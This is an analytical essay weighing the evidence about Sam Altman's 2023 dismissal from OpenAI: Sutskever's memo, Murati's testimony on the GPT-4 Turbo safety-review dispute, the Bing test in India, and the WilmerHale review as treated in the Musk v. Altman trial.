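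The Amodei episode is weaker evidence. Dario Amodei, who went on to run Anthropic with his sister Daniela, had left OpenAI by 2021, so the events were at least two years old. Sutskever blamed Altman for failing to give a clear answer to demands that Sutskever thought were unfair and should have been rejected outright. This criticism of Altman's indecision does not show that he lied.

Screenshots are better evidence than Murati's recollections alone because they preserve what people wrote at the time, but they cannot show what she left out or whether the statements in them were true. The Y Combinator claim lacks that advantage. It reached the directors through three retellings, from Lightcap to Murati, from Murati to Sutskever, and from Sutskever to the directors. If each retelling had a 90 percent chance of preserving the substance, the chance that the claim arrived intact would be 0.9 ×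 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, assuming Lightcap had it right to begin with.

Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named. "It didn't occur to me," he said, adding that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, two OpenAI colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. He recalled no discussion with other directors about approaching the people he named. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

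Eddy, who was defending OpenAI and had reason to make the memo look weak, did not get Sutskever to withdraw it. When she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He did concede that he had mistaken strong belief for knowledge.

Altman responded in general terms at trial. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he said there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board", and that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation for a story that passed through several people, but it is less convincing for the Pachocki dispute, because Sutskever heard at least half of the conflicting statements from Altman himself.

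### One accusation, from its origin to the board

Sutskever titled one section of the memo "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and former general counsel. The DSB is the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed the risks of new models before release. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of OpenAI's main language model.

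The claim starts with whatever Kwon thought, and told Altman, about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's review. Altman then spoke to Murati. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said in her deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety board. Murati gave Sutskever her account and the screenshots. He put them under a heading that contained the word "lying" and sent them to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo.

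Sutskever had no direct knowledge of what Kwon had told Altman or what Altman had told Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

Lying also requires that Altman knew his statement was false. If Kwon had told him that no law required the review, and Altman passed this on as "legal says we can skip it", Kwon could still truthfully tell Murati that he had never advised skipping it. Every screenshot would be genuine, and Altman would have been careless or slippery without inventing anything. If Kwon had never discussed the matter with him, a deliberate lie would be much more likely.

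An email to Kwon would have done much to distinguish these cases. The safety board's records should have shown whether it had reviewed the model, and any director was entitled to inspect them. Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI every day, could have asked in person. A finding that the safety board had reviewed the model would not have excused a false statement to Murati, but it would have changed how much the statement mattered.

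The accusation may still be true, and it has better support today than the memo gave it in 2023, because Murati has since repeated the core of it under oath from her own knowledge. The directors were also free to ask her themselves. But the accusation in the memo was that Altman had deceived an executive, which was evidence about his candor with the nonprofit board only because it suggested that he might treat directors the same way.

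### His interests

Sutskever had personal reasons to resent Altman in 2023. According to press reports that November, his role at OpenAI had been reduced that autumn, and he wrote in the memo that Altman had undermined him. Losing influence may have led him to see deceit in decisions that others would call reorganisation. But he later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which would mean his doubts came before that loss of influence. His testimony is the only evidence for the earlier date.

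Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which could compete with OpenAI for researchers and investors. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, not because of Altman. He might gain from damage to OpenAI's reputation, but he would also lose a great deal of money through his stake in the company. He told the jury that the stake had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and was worth about $7 billion when he testified, Reuters reported. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) described him as one of the company's largest individual shareholders.

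At the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer had told him not to put a figure on his stake in OpenAI, and Hixson ordered a second session to settle the matter. Sutskever also said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, though he wasn't sure. Musk was seeking up to $150 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Sutskever therefore had strong reasons to play down the memo, but he confirmed its central charge before the jury.

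His concessions about what he had not checked call for more caution, because they helped the company in which he held shares. But they are probably accurate, since they also embarrassed him, and Kwon or Lightcap could have contradicted him if he had consulted them. He said he had not discussed the lawsuit with Altman, Brockman or anyone else at OpenAI, and that he had last spoken to Altman about ten months or a year before the deposition.

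Sutskever denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and he had opposed Musk's earlier proposal to merge it with Tesla, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he told the court, as ABC7 News reported. His testimony hurt each side on a different question, which makes it harder to explain as loyalty to either.

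### His change of side

Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that by the Monday morning after the dismissal, Sutskever was saying he "deeply regrets" his part in it and threatening to leave unless the board resigned. He was still a board member when he signed the staff letter demanding that the board resign.

Sutskever had badly misjudged how the staff would react. Hagey had written that he expected them to cheer. At his deposition he denied this, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Reuters reported that he told the jury he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and had not known at first of Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and other employees. He was also unhappy that the other directors were open to merging with Anthropic. By Monday he had reason to think that the company he had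 helped found might not survive the decision to remove Altman.

Sutskever said at trial that he had signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported, and Mint, citing Forbes, quoted him calling it a "Hail Mary". Musk's lawyer had asked him at the deposition whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he feared for his own shares, and he said he had not been concerned. But the value of those shares depended on the company's survival, so saving OpenAI would also protect his wealth.

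None of this required Sutskever to think his accusations were wrong. He could believe that Altman lied and still want him back if the alternative was losing the company. He publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions", and at his deposition he criticized the process as rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience. In 2026 he still testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", Reuters reported.

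Sutskever's farewell post of 14 May 2024 is harder to reconcile with the memo. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, under Altman, Brockman and Murati. He may have changed his mind about Altman, but departing founders usually write politely, and he had a large stake in the company. His sworn answers are better evidence of what he thought than the post.

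### Safety and management

The known parts of Sutskever's memo give little support to the common view that he took part in Altman's dismissal out of concern for safety. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, told Bloomberg in June 2024 that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety and that people like Altman, interested in profits, did not. But only the memo's claim about GPT-4 Turbo concerns a safety procedure. The rest concern conflicting instructions, rivalries between executives, retaliation, and Altman's and Brockman's records at earlier companies. Eddy also referred to Sutskever's first conversation with Toner as being about Altman's "management problems".

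Sutskever saw management and safety as partly linked. At trial, he included the creation of safe artificial general intelligence among the goals that Altman's conduct did not serve. If executives cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about a safety review, they cannot run the review properly. But none of the published passages contains an allegation that OpenAI was about to release something dangerous.

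The unpublished pages could change this assessment. The screenshots under the GPT-4 Turbo heading might contain Kwon's own words contradicting Altman, which would make Sutskever's failure to ask Kwon less important. Other pages may describe events that Sutskever saw himself, or safety problems that the lawyers had no reason to raise in a case about OpenAI's nonprofit status. The Brockman memo might show why the directors removed him as chairman the same day they fired Altman, and whether Murati was its main source too.

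The most useful evidence on candor would be a dated example of Altman giving the nonprofit board false information. The Pachocki dispute is the closest example in the published passages, because Sutskever was a director, although Altman was dealing with him in Sutskever's role as chief scientist. If the remaining pages contain nothing closer, the memo is mainly evidence of how Altman treated his executives, and the case that he misled the board depends on what Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo knew for themselves.

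## Murati's complaints and the disputed safety reviews

Much of the case against Altman depends on Mira Murati, who supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and became chief technology officer in May 2022, overseeing the research, product and safety teams, but was never a director. She left in September 2024 and founded a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, a few months later. On 6 May 2026 the jury in Musk v. Altman watched a video of her deposition, in which she described how Altman had treated her and other executives. She also described a new model that Altman had said did not need a safety review.

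### What the deployment safety board did

OpenAI and Microsoft shared the deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. Microsoft had good reason to take part because it built OpenAI's models into products such as Bing, and a danger that one company missed could reach the public through the other. But this also gave a say in safety reviews to an investor that stood to gain from quick releases. Neither the summary nor the press reports of Murati's and Sutskever's testimony name the board's members, so outsiders cannot tell how many came from Microsoft or how easily members could refuse a release that Altman wanted.

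The safety board's approval meant that people inside the two companies had reviewed a model and agreed to its release, not that the nonprofit board had agreed. No account describes an independent director sitting on the safety board or the directors voting on its decisions. The approval still mattered to the directors because they were part-time and could not test a model themselves. They could ask whether the safety board had approved it, but if the answer was wrong, they had almost no other way to find out.

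Someone also had to decide which releases needed a review. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before it dismissed Altman. The model was a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, which the company had been selling since March. A manager could honestly doubt that an update to a released model needed a full review, but an approaching launch date could also give him a reason to favor that view.

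### Altman, Kwon and GPT-4 Turbo

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not have to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, she said "No," according to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about GPT-4 Turbo when she reached the section of his memo on Kwon's opinion.

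After speaking to Altman, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". She called this "misalignment" and said she made sure the model went through the safety board, to be safe.

Murati's account is much better evidence than the memo, whose author had heard neither man. She heard both statements herself and says she arranged the review. The only part she did not witness is whatever passed between Kwon and Altman.

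Her testimony also undercuts part of the case Musk's lawyers put to the jury. The day after jurors watched her deposition, Molo asked Schizer, the nonprofit expert, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. If Murati is right, there was a review, so the first half of the assumption is false.

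That leaves the false statement, which is less serious than an unreviewed release. Schizer's reasoning still applies. A chief executive who wrongly tells his technology chief that a review is unnecessary creates a risk even if she catches the mistake, because the next person he tells may not check.

### Whether it was a misunderstanding

The lawyer asked Murati whether Altman was "telling the truth", which can refer to whether a statement is accurate or whether the speaker believes it. Her "No" clearly means that the statement was wrong. Peters reported her answer as testimony that Altman had lied to her, but neither she nor the lawyer used the word "lied" in the exchange he quoted.

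Several things favor an innocent explanation. Kwon may have given Altman a narrow legal answer that Altman took for permission, and it may have been unsettled whether an updated model needed a new review. Murati exposed Altman's claim by asking one colleague, and a careful liar would have avoided naming a source she could consult the same day. There is also no report that Altman resisted once she sent the model for review.

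On the other hand, the error worked in OpenAI's favor, because it removed a step before a product launch. A chief executive who makes honest mistakes about reviews should sometimes believe that one is required when it is not. Hagey reported another incident in which Altman overstated a safety clearance, and if both accounts are right, chance becomes a weaker explanation. Altman also attributed the model's exemption to the legal department rather than to his own judgment, which would have discouraged most people from arguing.

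Reports of Altman's testimony do not include a specific answer to Murati's evidence. Tech Brew reported that Molo raised her evidence and McCauley's on cross-examination, and DW reported that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman was not trustworthy. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he was honest. His lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of parading unsubstantiated claims.

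Press reports of the trial include no account from Kwon either. OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, came closest to a defense when she questioned Sutskever. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, she asked whether he knew that Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, and whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. Her questions suggest OpenAI might have argued that Kwon was not upset and that Altman never obstructed the review. But her questions are not evidence, and Sutskever could not answer them.

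OpenAI's lawyers may have left the subject alone because it had little to do with whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, so their silence is not an admission. But Kwon still works at OpenAI, now as its chief strategy officer, and a single message from 2023 in which he told Altman that the review was unnecessary would largely clear Altman. No such message has surfaced in coverage of the case. Altman's statement was very probably false, and he probably had no good basis for making it. Without Kwon's account, it remains uncertain whether Altman knew it was false.

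### The GPT-4 approvals and the test in India

Two earlier incidents involve the directors themselves. Hagey described both in *The Optimist* and in an extract that The Wall Street Journal published in March 2025. According to Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, she based her account on dozens of interviews with insiders. Such interviews can be accurate, but they are not sworn testimony, and readers usually cannot tell which insider is speaking.

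By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. If accurate, this would be the clearest known example of Altman giving the nonprofit board false information about a specific fact. The published parts of Sutskever's memo contain no such example. The incident would also matter more than the GPT-4 Turbo statement for judging his candor with the board, because he was speaking to the directors themselves about a release decision before them.

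The evidence for it is thinner. In May 2024, Toner complained of inaccurate information on safety processes, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Her complaint fits Hagey's story, but Toner is the person who found the discrepancy in that story and may well be its source, so her statement and Hagey's account should count as one piece of evidence. Altman may have repeated a subordinate's mistaken summary, or counted a conditional approval as a final one. The safety board's own records from that winter would show whether he was wrong, but not whether he knew it.

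The India incident has firmer support. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that a small test had used an early version of the model, which the safety board reviewed only afterwards. Because this admission reversed Microsoft's own denial, it is strong evidence and settles that the test took place without prior approval.

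Microsoft's admission does not cover what the directors knew. Hagey reported that they learned of the test when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of her reporting, treats this as a failure by Altman to disclose the test. Microsoft ran the test, so the charge against Altman depends on whether he knew about it by the time of the meeting. If he did, he fell short of candor even if no director asked, because the directors could not have known to ask. A board set up to supervise safety would want to hear that OpenAI's largest investor had breached the main safety procedure, even in a small test.

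In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi called Hagey's article "by far the most well-researched and complete piece" on the dismissal. He added that anonymous sources had confirmed his own earlier account. This is limited support for the disputed details, since those sources may include people who also spoke to Hagey.

### Opposite things to different people

Murati's main complaint was broader than any one review. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times. She said he was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others. Bloomberg Government attributed the chaos to Musk, almost certainly by mistake, since Musk left the nonprofit board the year she joined the company and her other quoted remarks are about Altman.

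Lawyers also asked Murati whether, by the fall of 2023, she had perceived that Altman was not candid, truthful or honest with her. After a very long pause she said "not always", according to a reporter's post that Dupré quoted. She said yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had set other executives against one another.

Most of the material in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and the lawyer's questions followed its wording closely, so her answers under oath largely confirm what she had told Sutskever in 2023. They make it much harder to argue that he misunderstood or exaggerated what she said, but they don't independently corroborate the memo.

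Murati had seen more of the events in the memo first-hand than Sutskever had, but she said only that Altman was not always honest, while Sutskever wrote of a consistent pattern of lying. She might have been understating her view because she was answering a hostile lawyer or was cautious about a former employer. Sutskever may also have made her exasperated complaints sound more absolute in the memo.

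The clearest outside support for Murati's complaints comes from Dario and Daniela Amodei, who reportedly described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites this account from journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The account is secondhand, and the Amodeis run Anthropic, a close competitor of OpenAI. But they left OpenAI in 2020, before Murati became chief technology officer, so their complaint cannot have grown out of her quarrels with Altman.

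Hagey's reporting suggests what those quarrels were about. According to TBPN, Murati told the board that Altman's management had caused years of dysfunction and that Brockman bypassed her authority by going directly to Altman. If a colleague could get her decisions reversed that way, her instructions held only until someone objected. Brockman also chaired the nonprofit board, so an executive in conflict with both men could appeal only to the independent directors.

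Murati called her criticism "completely management related", Peters reported. She said she had been asking Altman to lead with clarity and not to undermine her ability to do a very hard job. She did not accuse him of wanting to release dangerous models. Her account agrees with OpenAI's May 2024 response to Toner, which cited the law firm's finding that the dismissal was not about product safety (Fortune, 2024).

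Management and safety are harder to separate than Murati or OpenAI suggested. Her example of bad management was a wrong statement about whether a model needed a safety review. A chief executive who agrees with whoever is in the room may not intend to deceive anyone, and the habit may do little harm in office politics. But if he does the same about a safety clearance, someone may release a model based on the wrong answer.

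Altman's conduct toward his executives is still only indirect evidence of how candid he was with the board. He dealt with Murati daily and under pressure, but saw the outside directors mostly at meetings, where they could compare what he had told them. Nothing he is known to have told the whole board resembles Murati's complaint as closely as the disputed remark about McCauley, which he allegedly made to a single director. What he said about the GPT-4 approvals would be the exception, if Hagey's account is right.

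### From private feedback to the directors

Murati took her complaints first to Altman. Hagey's account helps explain the memo's charge that he then retaliated. Altman brought Diane Yoon, OpenAI's head of human resources, to his one-to-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until Murati told him she did not intend to share her feedback with the board.

If Hagey's account is accurate, it is more serious for Altman than most of the memo. A chief executive who makes a senior colleague uncomfortable until she promises to keep quiet is keeping information from his directors. The arrangement may also have been ordinary, since bringing in human resources protects both people once a senior executive has criticised her boss in writing. Murati may have offered her assurance only to end the awkwardness. Yoon could say which explanation is right, but coverage of the trial has included no account from her.

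The independent directors learned of Murati's complaints from Sutskever, who passed on her screenshots, and from their own conversations with her. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, but he did not definitely remember doing so. If he did, she knew that her material was part of a written case for the directors.

The public learned of Murati's role on 7 March 2024, when The New York Times, relying on unnamed people, reported that she had written a private memo to Altman questioning his management and had shared her concerns with the board. Murati responded by posting on X a message she had sent to her staff. She wrote that she had never approached the board about Altman but had given feedback when individual directors asked for it, and that Altman already knew all of it. She described a strong working partnership with him, denied supporting the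 dismissal, and accused the former directors of trying to make her a scapegoat.

Parts of Murati's message can be true alongside Sutskever's testimony, since she could have waited for the directors to call while he took her screenshots to them. But Sutskever also testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman, which her message does not suggest. Nolan cited a report by Hao in The Atlantic that Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". That remark also reached the public second-hand, and without the rest of the conversation it is hard to know whether she wanted him to leave or to change.

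Murati testified in her deposition that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and she worked for his return while she was interim chief executive. Toner said in her own deposition that Murati had waited to see which way the wind was blowing, without realizing that "she was the wind". According to Big Technology, Toner also complained that Murati had no interest in explaining to her team how her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judged that Murati's documents mostly make her own story more confusing.

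The confusion in Murati's accounts concerns her part in the dismissal much more than Altman's conduct, and her interests differed between the two subjects. In March 2024 she worked for Altman and had strong reason to praise their partnership. By the time of her deposition she ran a competitor and no longer needed his approval, though she might have benefited from damage to his reputation. Kwon could have contradicted her claim that Altman had misinformed her, and the claim was hard to reconcile with her own public message. Her sworn account of Altman's conduct therefore deserves more weight. On whether she helped to bring about the dismissal, all of her accounts protect her, and Sutskever's and Toner's testimony is at least as credible.

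Some of the apparent contradiction in Murati's conduct also disappears if she wanted the directors to restrain Altman rather than dismiss him. An employee can report a manager without expecting the company to dismiss him immediately. The directors were entitled to conclude from her evidence that he should go, but she was one of the few people who could have told them how the staff would react.

### A check by an executive

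According to Murati, GPT-4 Turbo went through the deployment safety board because she insisted on it. Her insistence was a check in the ordinary sense, because it changed what management did. But Murati ranked below the chief executive and used a procedure inside the company, and the nonprofit board had no part in it.

If Murati had believed Altman or been away that week, OpenAI would have released the model without a review, and nothing in the known record suggests that the directors would have found out beforehand. The safeguard depended on an executive who doubted her boss enough to call a lawyer and had the rank to act on the answer. In India, nobody with similar doubts intervened in time, and Microsoft ran its test before the safety board approved it.

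As far as the testimony shows, even the internal check was modest. Murati established that the safety board looked at GPT-4 Turbo, but she is not reported to have said that it found a problem, asked for changes or delayed the release. If a review passes every model on schedule, the models may be sound, or the reviewers may be unable to block a release.

The dispute over the three GPT-4 enhancements is the only one of these incidents in which a director did the checking. Toner asked for evidence of the approvals and received enough to discover that two were missing, so the directors' right to inspect records had some practical value. If OpenAI then held back the two features until the safety board approved them, the nonprofit board exercised a real, if small, check on a commercial release. If OpenAI released them anyway, Toner uncovered a false statement without changing the outcome. The directors'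 minutes from that winter, or the release dates of the two features, could show which happened.

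## The WilmerHale review and the case for Altman

OpenAI's internal records could settle several of the disputes over what Altman told his directors and executives. The public has read only the fragments that surfaced in court, but lawyers at the firm WilmerHale had much wider access. OpenAI's new board hired them in December 2023 to examine Altman's dismissal, and Altman had agreed to the inquiry when he returned. Three months later the board declared its full confidence in him. OpenAI has since used the review to answer his critics, although it has published only a short summary of the findings.

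### Who ran the review

Two of the new directors, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and former United States Treasury secretary Larry Summers, chaired the board's Special Committee overseeing the review. They interviewed several leading law firms before choosing two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023).

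OpenAI announced the result of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024. It said the lawyers had reviewed the events surrounding the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive, along with management and governance issues that had reached the former board or that the lawyers identified themselves. That mandate was wide enough to cover Sutskever's memo, Murati's complaints and the ownership of the Startup Fund, though it does not show how far the lawyers pursued each issue. *An OA update*, an online post written before the announcement, correctly predicted that Altman would win. It also guessed that the investigation's scope had been narrow from the start, which the published mandate does not support.

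WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the former board and other witnesses. The committee wrote that "many" employees had cooperated, so some may have declined, and a private law firm cannot compel anyone to talk. Witnesses in such interviews also usually aren't under oath or questioned by an opposing lawyer. WilmerHale saw far more material than the jurors in Musk v. Altman did, but the jurors heard witnesses whom both sides could question.

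The Special Committee, not WilmerHale, issued the published summary, which is less than 500 words long. It does not mention the launch of ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, the dispute over what McCauley had said about Toner, or any safety review. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the company had not explained what caused the "loss of trust" or how it had led to Altman's dismissal.

### Whether a written report exists

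It was unclear from the beginning whether WilmerHale would write a report, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* called a key question. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told the publication that companies like to have law firms run such inquiries because attorney-client privilege protects the findings, and that publishing them is generally not in a company's interest. A board that wants to limit what could leak, or what a court could order it to disclose, has a reason to take the conclusions orally.

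OpenAI's announcement is consistent with that practice. The committee wrote that WilmerHale had briefed it several times on the review's progress and conclusions, but did not mention a written report. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026) relays a February 2026 Reuters statement that OpenAI had not made "the report" public. Taken literally, this means that a report exists, but journalists often use the word for the conclusions of any inquiry.

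The court record does not show whether a WilmerHale report exists either. Musk's lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the review away from the jury. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) describes the five exhibits attached to their request: a set of resolutions for adoption, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None was a report by WilmerHale, which could mean that no report exists, or that OpenAI has one and withheld it as privileged.

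The committee members and WilmerHale's lawyers know the conclusions. The full board acted on the committee's recommendation, but neither the announcement nor the judge's order shows how much detail the board received. Neither shows that anyone else, including Altman and the directors who dismissed him, received more than the public did.

Musk objected that OpenAI planned to show jurors a one-sided summary while limiting his ability to examine the review's scope and independence. He also argued that jurors might defer to a prominent firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts, PYMNTS reported. His lawyers complained of "selective privilege disclosures," a familiar legal objection that a client may keep its lawyers' work secret or rely on it in court, but should not reveal the favorable conclusions and hide the rest.

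On 25 March 2026 Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed. She allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but barred the defense's witnesses from telling jurors that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation that the company relied on. She reasoned that references to the review's scope or nature would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She saw no basis for admitting any of the five exhibits.

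She did not find that the review was biased or wrong, and she applied similar reasoning to some of Musk's evidence. She excluded testimony in which McCauley responded to passages from a Wall Street Journal article about the dismissal, because the article was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. She allowed Toner's answers about the article in The Economist because Toner had co-written it. The jury therefore heard the former directors' accusations without hearing that a law firm had investigated them. This put OpenAI at a disadvantage on Altman's character, which the company could have avoided only by exposing the review to questions.

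### What the findings establish

WilmerHale concluded that the former board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The announcement said that Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors. WilmerHale therefore found that the directors had accurately described their reasons for acting, but this finding does not by itself establish that they were right about his candor.

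The finding counts in the directors' favor because, on the evidence WilmerHale saw, they had not invented the complaint about candor to cover some other motive. It also makes it harder to argue that they thought of the complaint only after the dismissal had gone badly.

OpenAI's summary contains no finding that the complaint was false. Taylor and Summers had good reason to publish such a finding if the evidence supported it, because it would have ended much of the controversy over their chief executive. They may have left it out to avoid a public quarrel with the former directors, or because they thought their decision didn't depend on it. Still, its absence is some evidence that the documents did not clearly refute the complaint.

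The phrase "breakdown in trust" is similarly noncommittal. Trust can break down because one person deceives another or because the other becomes unreasonably suspicious, and the committee did not say which had happened. It also did not identify the incidents that led to the breakdown.

WilmerHale also found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. This agrees with Sutskever's later testimony about the staff. The finding also shows that the directors were partly trying to address the executives' complaints, although the November 2023 announcement mentioned only Altman's communications with the board. The directors may have seen both as one problem of honesty. If not, the announcement gave an accurate reason but omitted another.

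The last finding is that the directors "acted within" their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These two conclusions are compatible, although some of the commentary treated the second as if it overruled the first. If a company's rules allow but do not require it to dismiss employees who are often late, then dismissing one of them is within its discretion but not mandatory.

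Neither the finding that the board had discretion to remove Altman nor the finding that his conduct did not mandate removal sets a demanding standard. The bylaws required no cause, so almost any honest reason would have fallen within the board's discretion. A board with that much freedom is also seldom obliged to dismiss anyone. The committee did not state what would have made removal mandatory, but a natural reading is conduct so serious that keeping him would have breached the directors' own duties. A chief executive could mislead his directors more than once without his conduct being that serious.

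The Japan Times (2024) reported that the review had cleared Altman of "any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". This is close to the wording of the published summary, but "cleared" suggests a judgment on whether he had done what the directors alleged, and the summary contains no such judgment.

Musk's lawyer described Altman's conduct over GPT-4 Turbo to Schizer, who said a board could not accept it. That view does not necessarily contradict WilmerHale's conclusion, because a board can refuse to accept conduct without dismissing the person responsible. It could reprimand him, require written reports, or order staff to send safety approvals directly to the directors. Schizer was also judging a hypothetical case, while WilmerHale was working from the documents.

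### The finding about safety

WilmerHale found that worries about "product safety or security" had not led to the dismissal. It also ruled out three other causes: how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the state of its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and business partners. Yet Toner has complained of inaccurate information about safety processes, and she and McCauley wrote in 2024 that Altman had undermined the board's oversight of internal safety protocols.

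These statements are easiest to reconcile if the directors objected to the quality of their information and not to the products. A finance chief might tell his board that auditors have approved the accounts of three subsidiaries when they have approved only one. If the directors dismissed him and the accounts turned out to be perfect, a law firm could correctly find that the decision did not arise from concerns about the company's finances. The directors would still have a serious complaint, because they had relied on an untrue assurance. Hagey's account of Altman, Toner and the three GPT-4 enhancements follows almost the same pattern.

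What the directors said and did at the time fits this explanation. Toner denied in November 2023, before WilmerHale had started work, that they had wanted to slow the company down. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that they agreed to bring Altman back because they saw no absolute safety problem that would justify letting the company dissolve. It would be strange for them to hand a dangerous project back to the man they thought was making it dangerous. The inference isn't conclusive, since Altman and most of the staff might otherwise have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board would have had no authority.

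A second possibility is that the committee worded its summary narrowly. The summary lists OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not Altman's statements to the directors, which were the subject of their complaint. "Product safety" is also different from the accuracy of what executives and directors were told about safety reviews. WilmerHale examined the issues that had reached the former board, and one section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. The committee published no conclusion about that accusation.

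Even so, the sentence it published is probably true. A law firm would be unlikely to let a client attribute an invented finding to it. The committee also included two conclusions that helped the former directors, that their announcement was accurate and that they had acted within their discretion. The committee had more freedom to leave findings out.

Taylor and Summers later went further than the summary. In their reply to Toner and McCauley in The Economist, they wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement". WilmerHale's published finding concerns why the directors acted, and the summary does not address whether OpenAI had a safety problem that should have led them to act.

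The former directors may also have restated their reasons once safety had become a more persuasive subject than candor. The November 2023 announcement did not mention safety, while their article six months later did. But Sutskever had put the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo in his memo before the dismissal, so the complaint about safety information was not invented later. The directors' concern with candor explains most of the apparent conflict, and the committee's wording explains why the summary does not address the rest.

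### The case for Altman

One argument for Altman is that the people who saw the most evidence kept him. WilmerHale could compare Sutskever's accusations with internal documents and question the people involved, which Sutskever mostly had not done. Taylor and Summers wrote that they had carefully considered the "ample input" Toner and McCauley gave the review. The committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board did so unanimously.

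Taylor and Summers published their reply on 30 May 2024, four days after the former directors' article. They did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI, and regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that the review had examined. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his management team. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quoted the first part of that assessment in its headline. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reported that Taylor and Summers did agree with the former directors that AI needs effective regulation.

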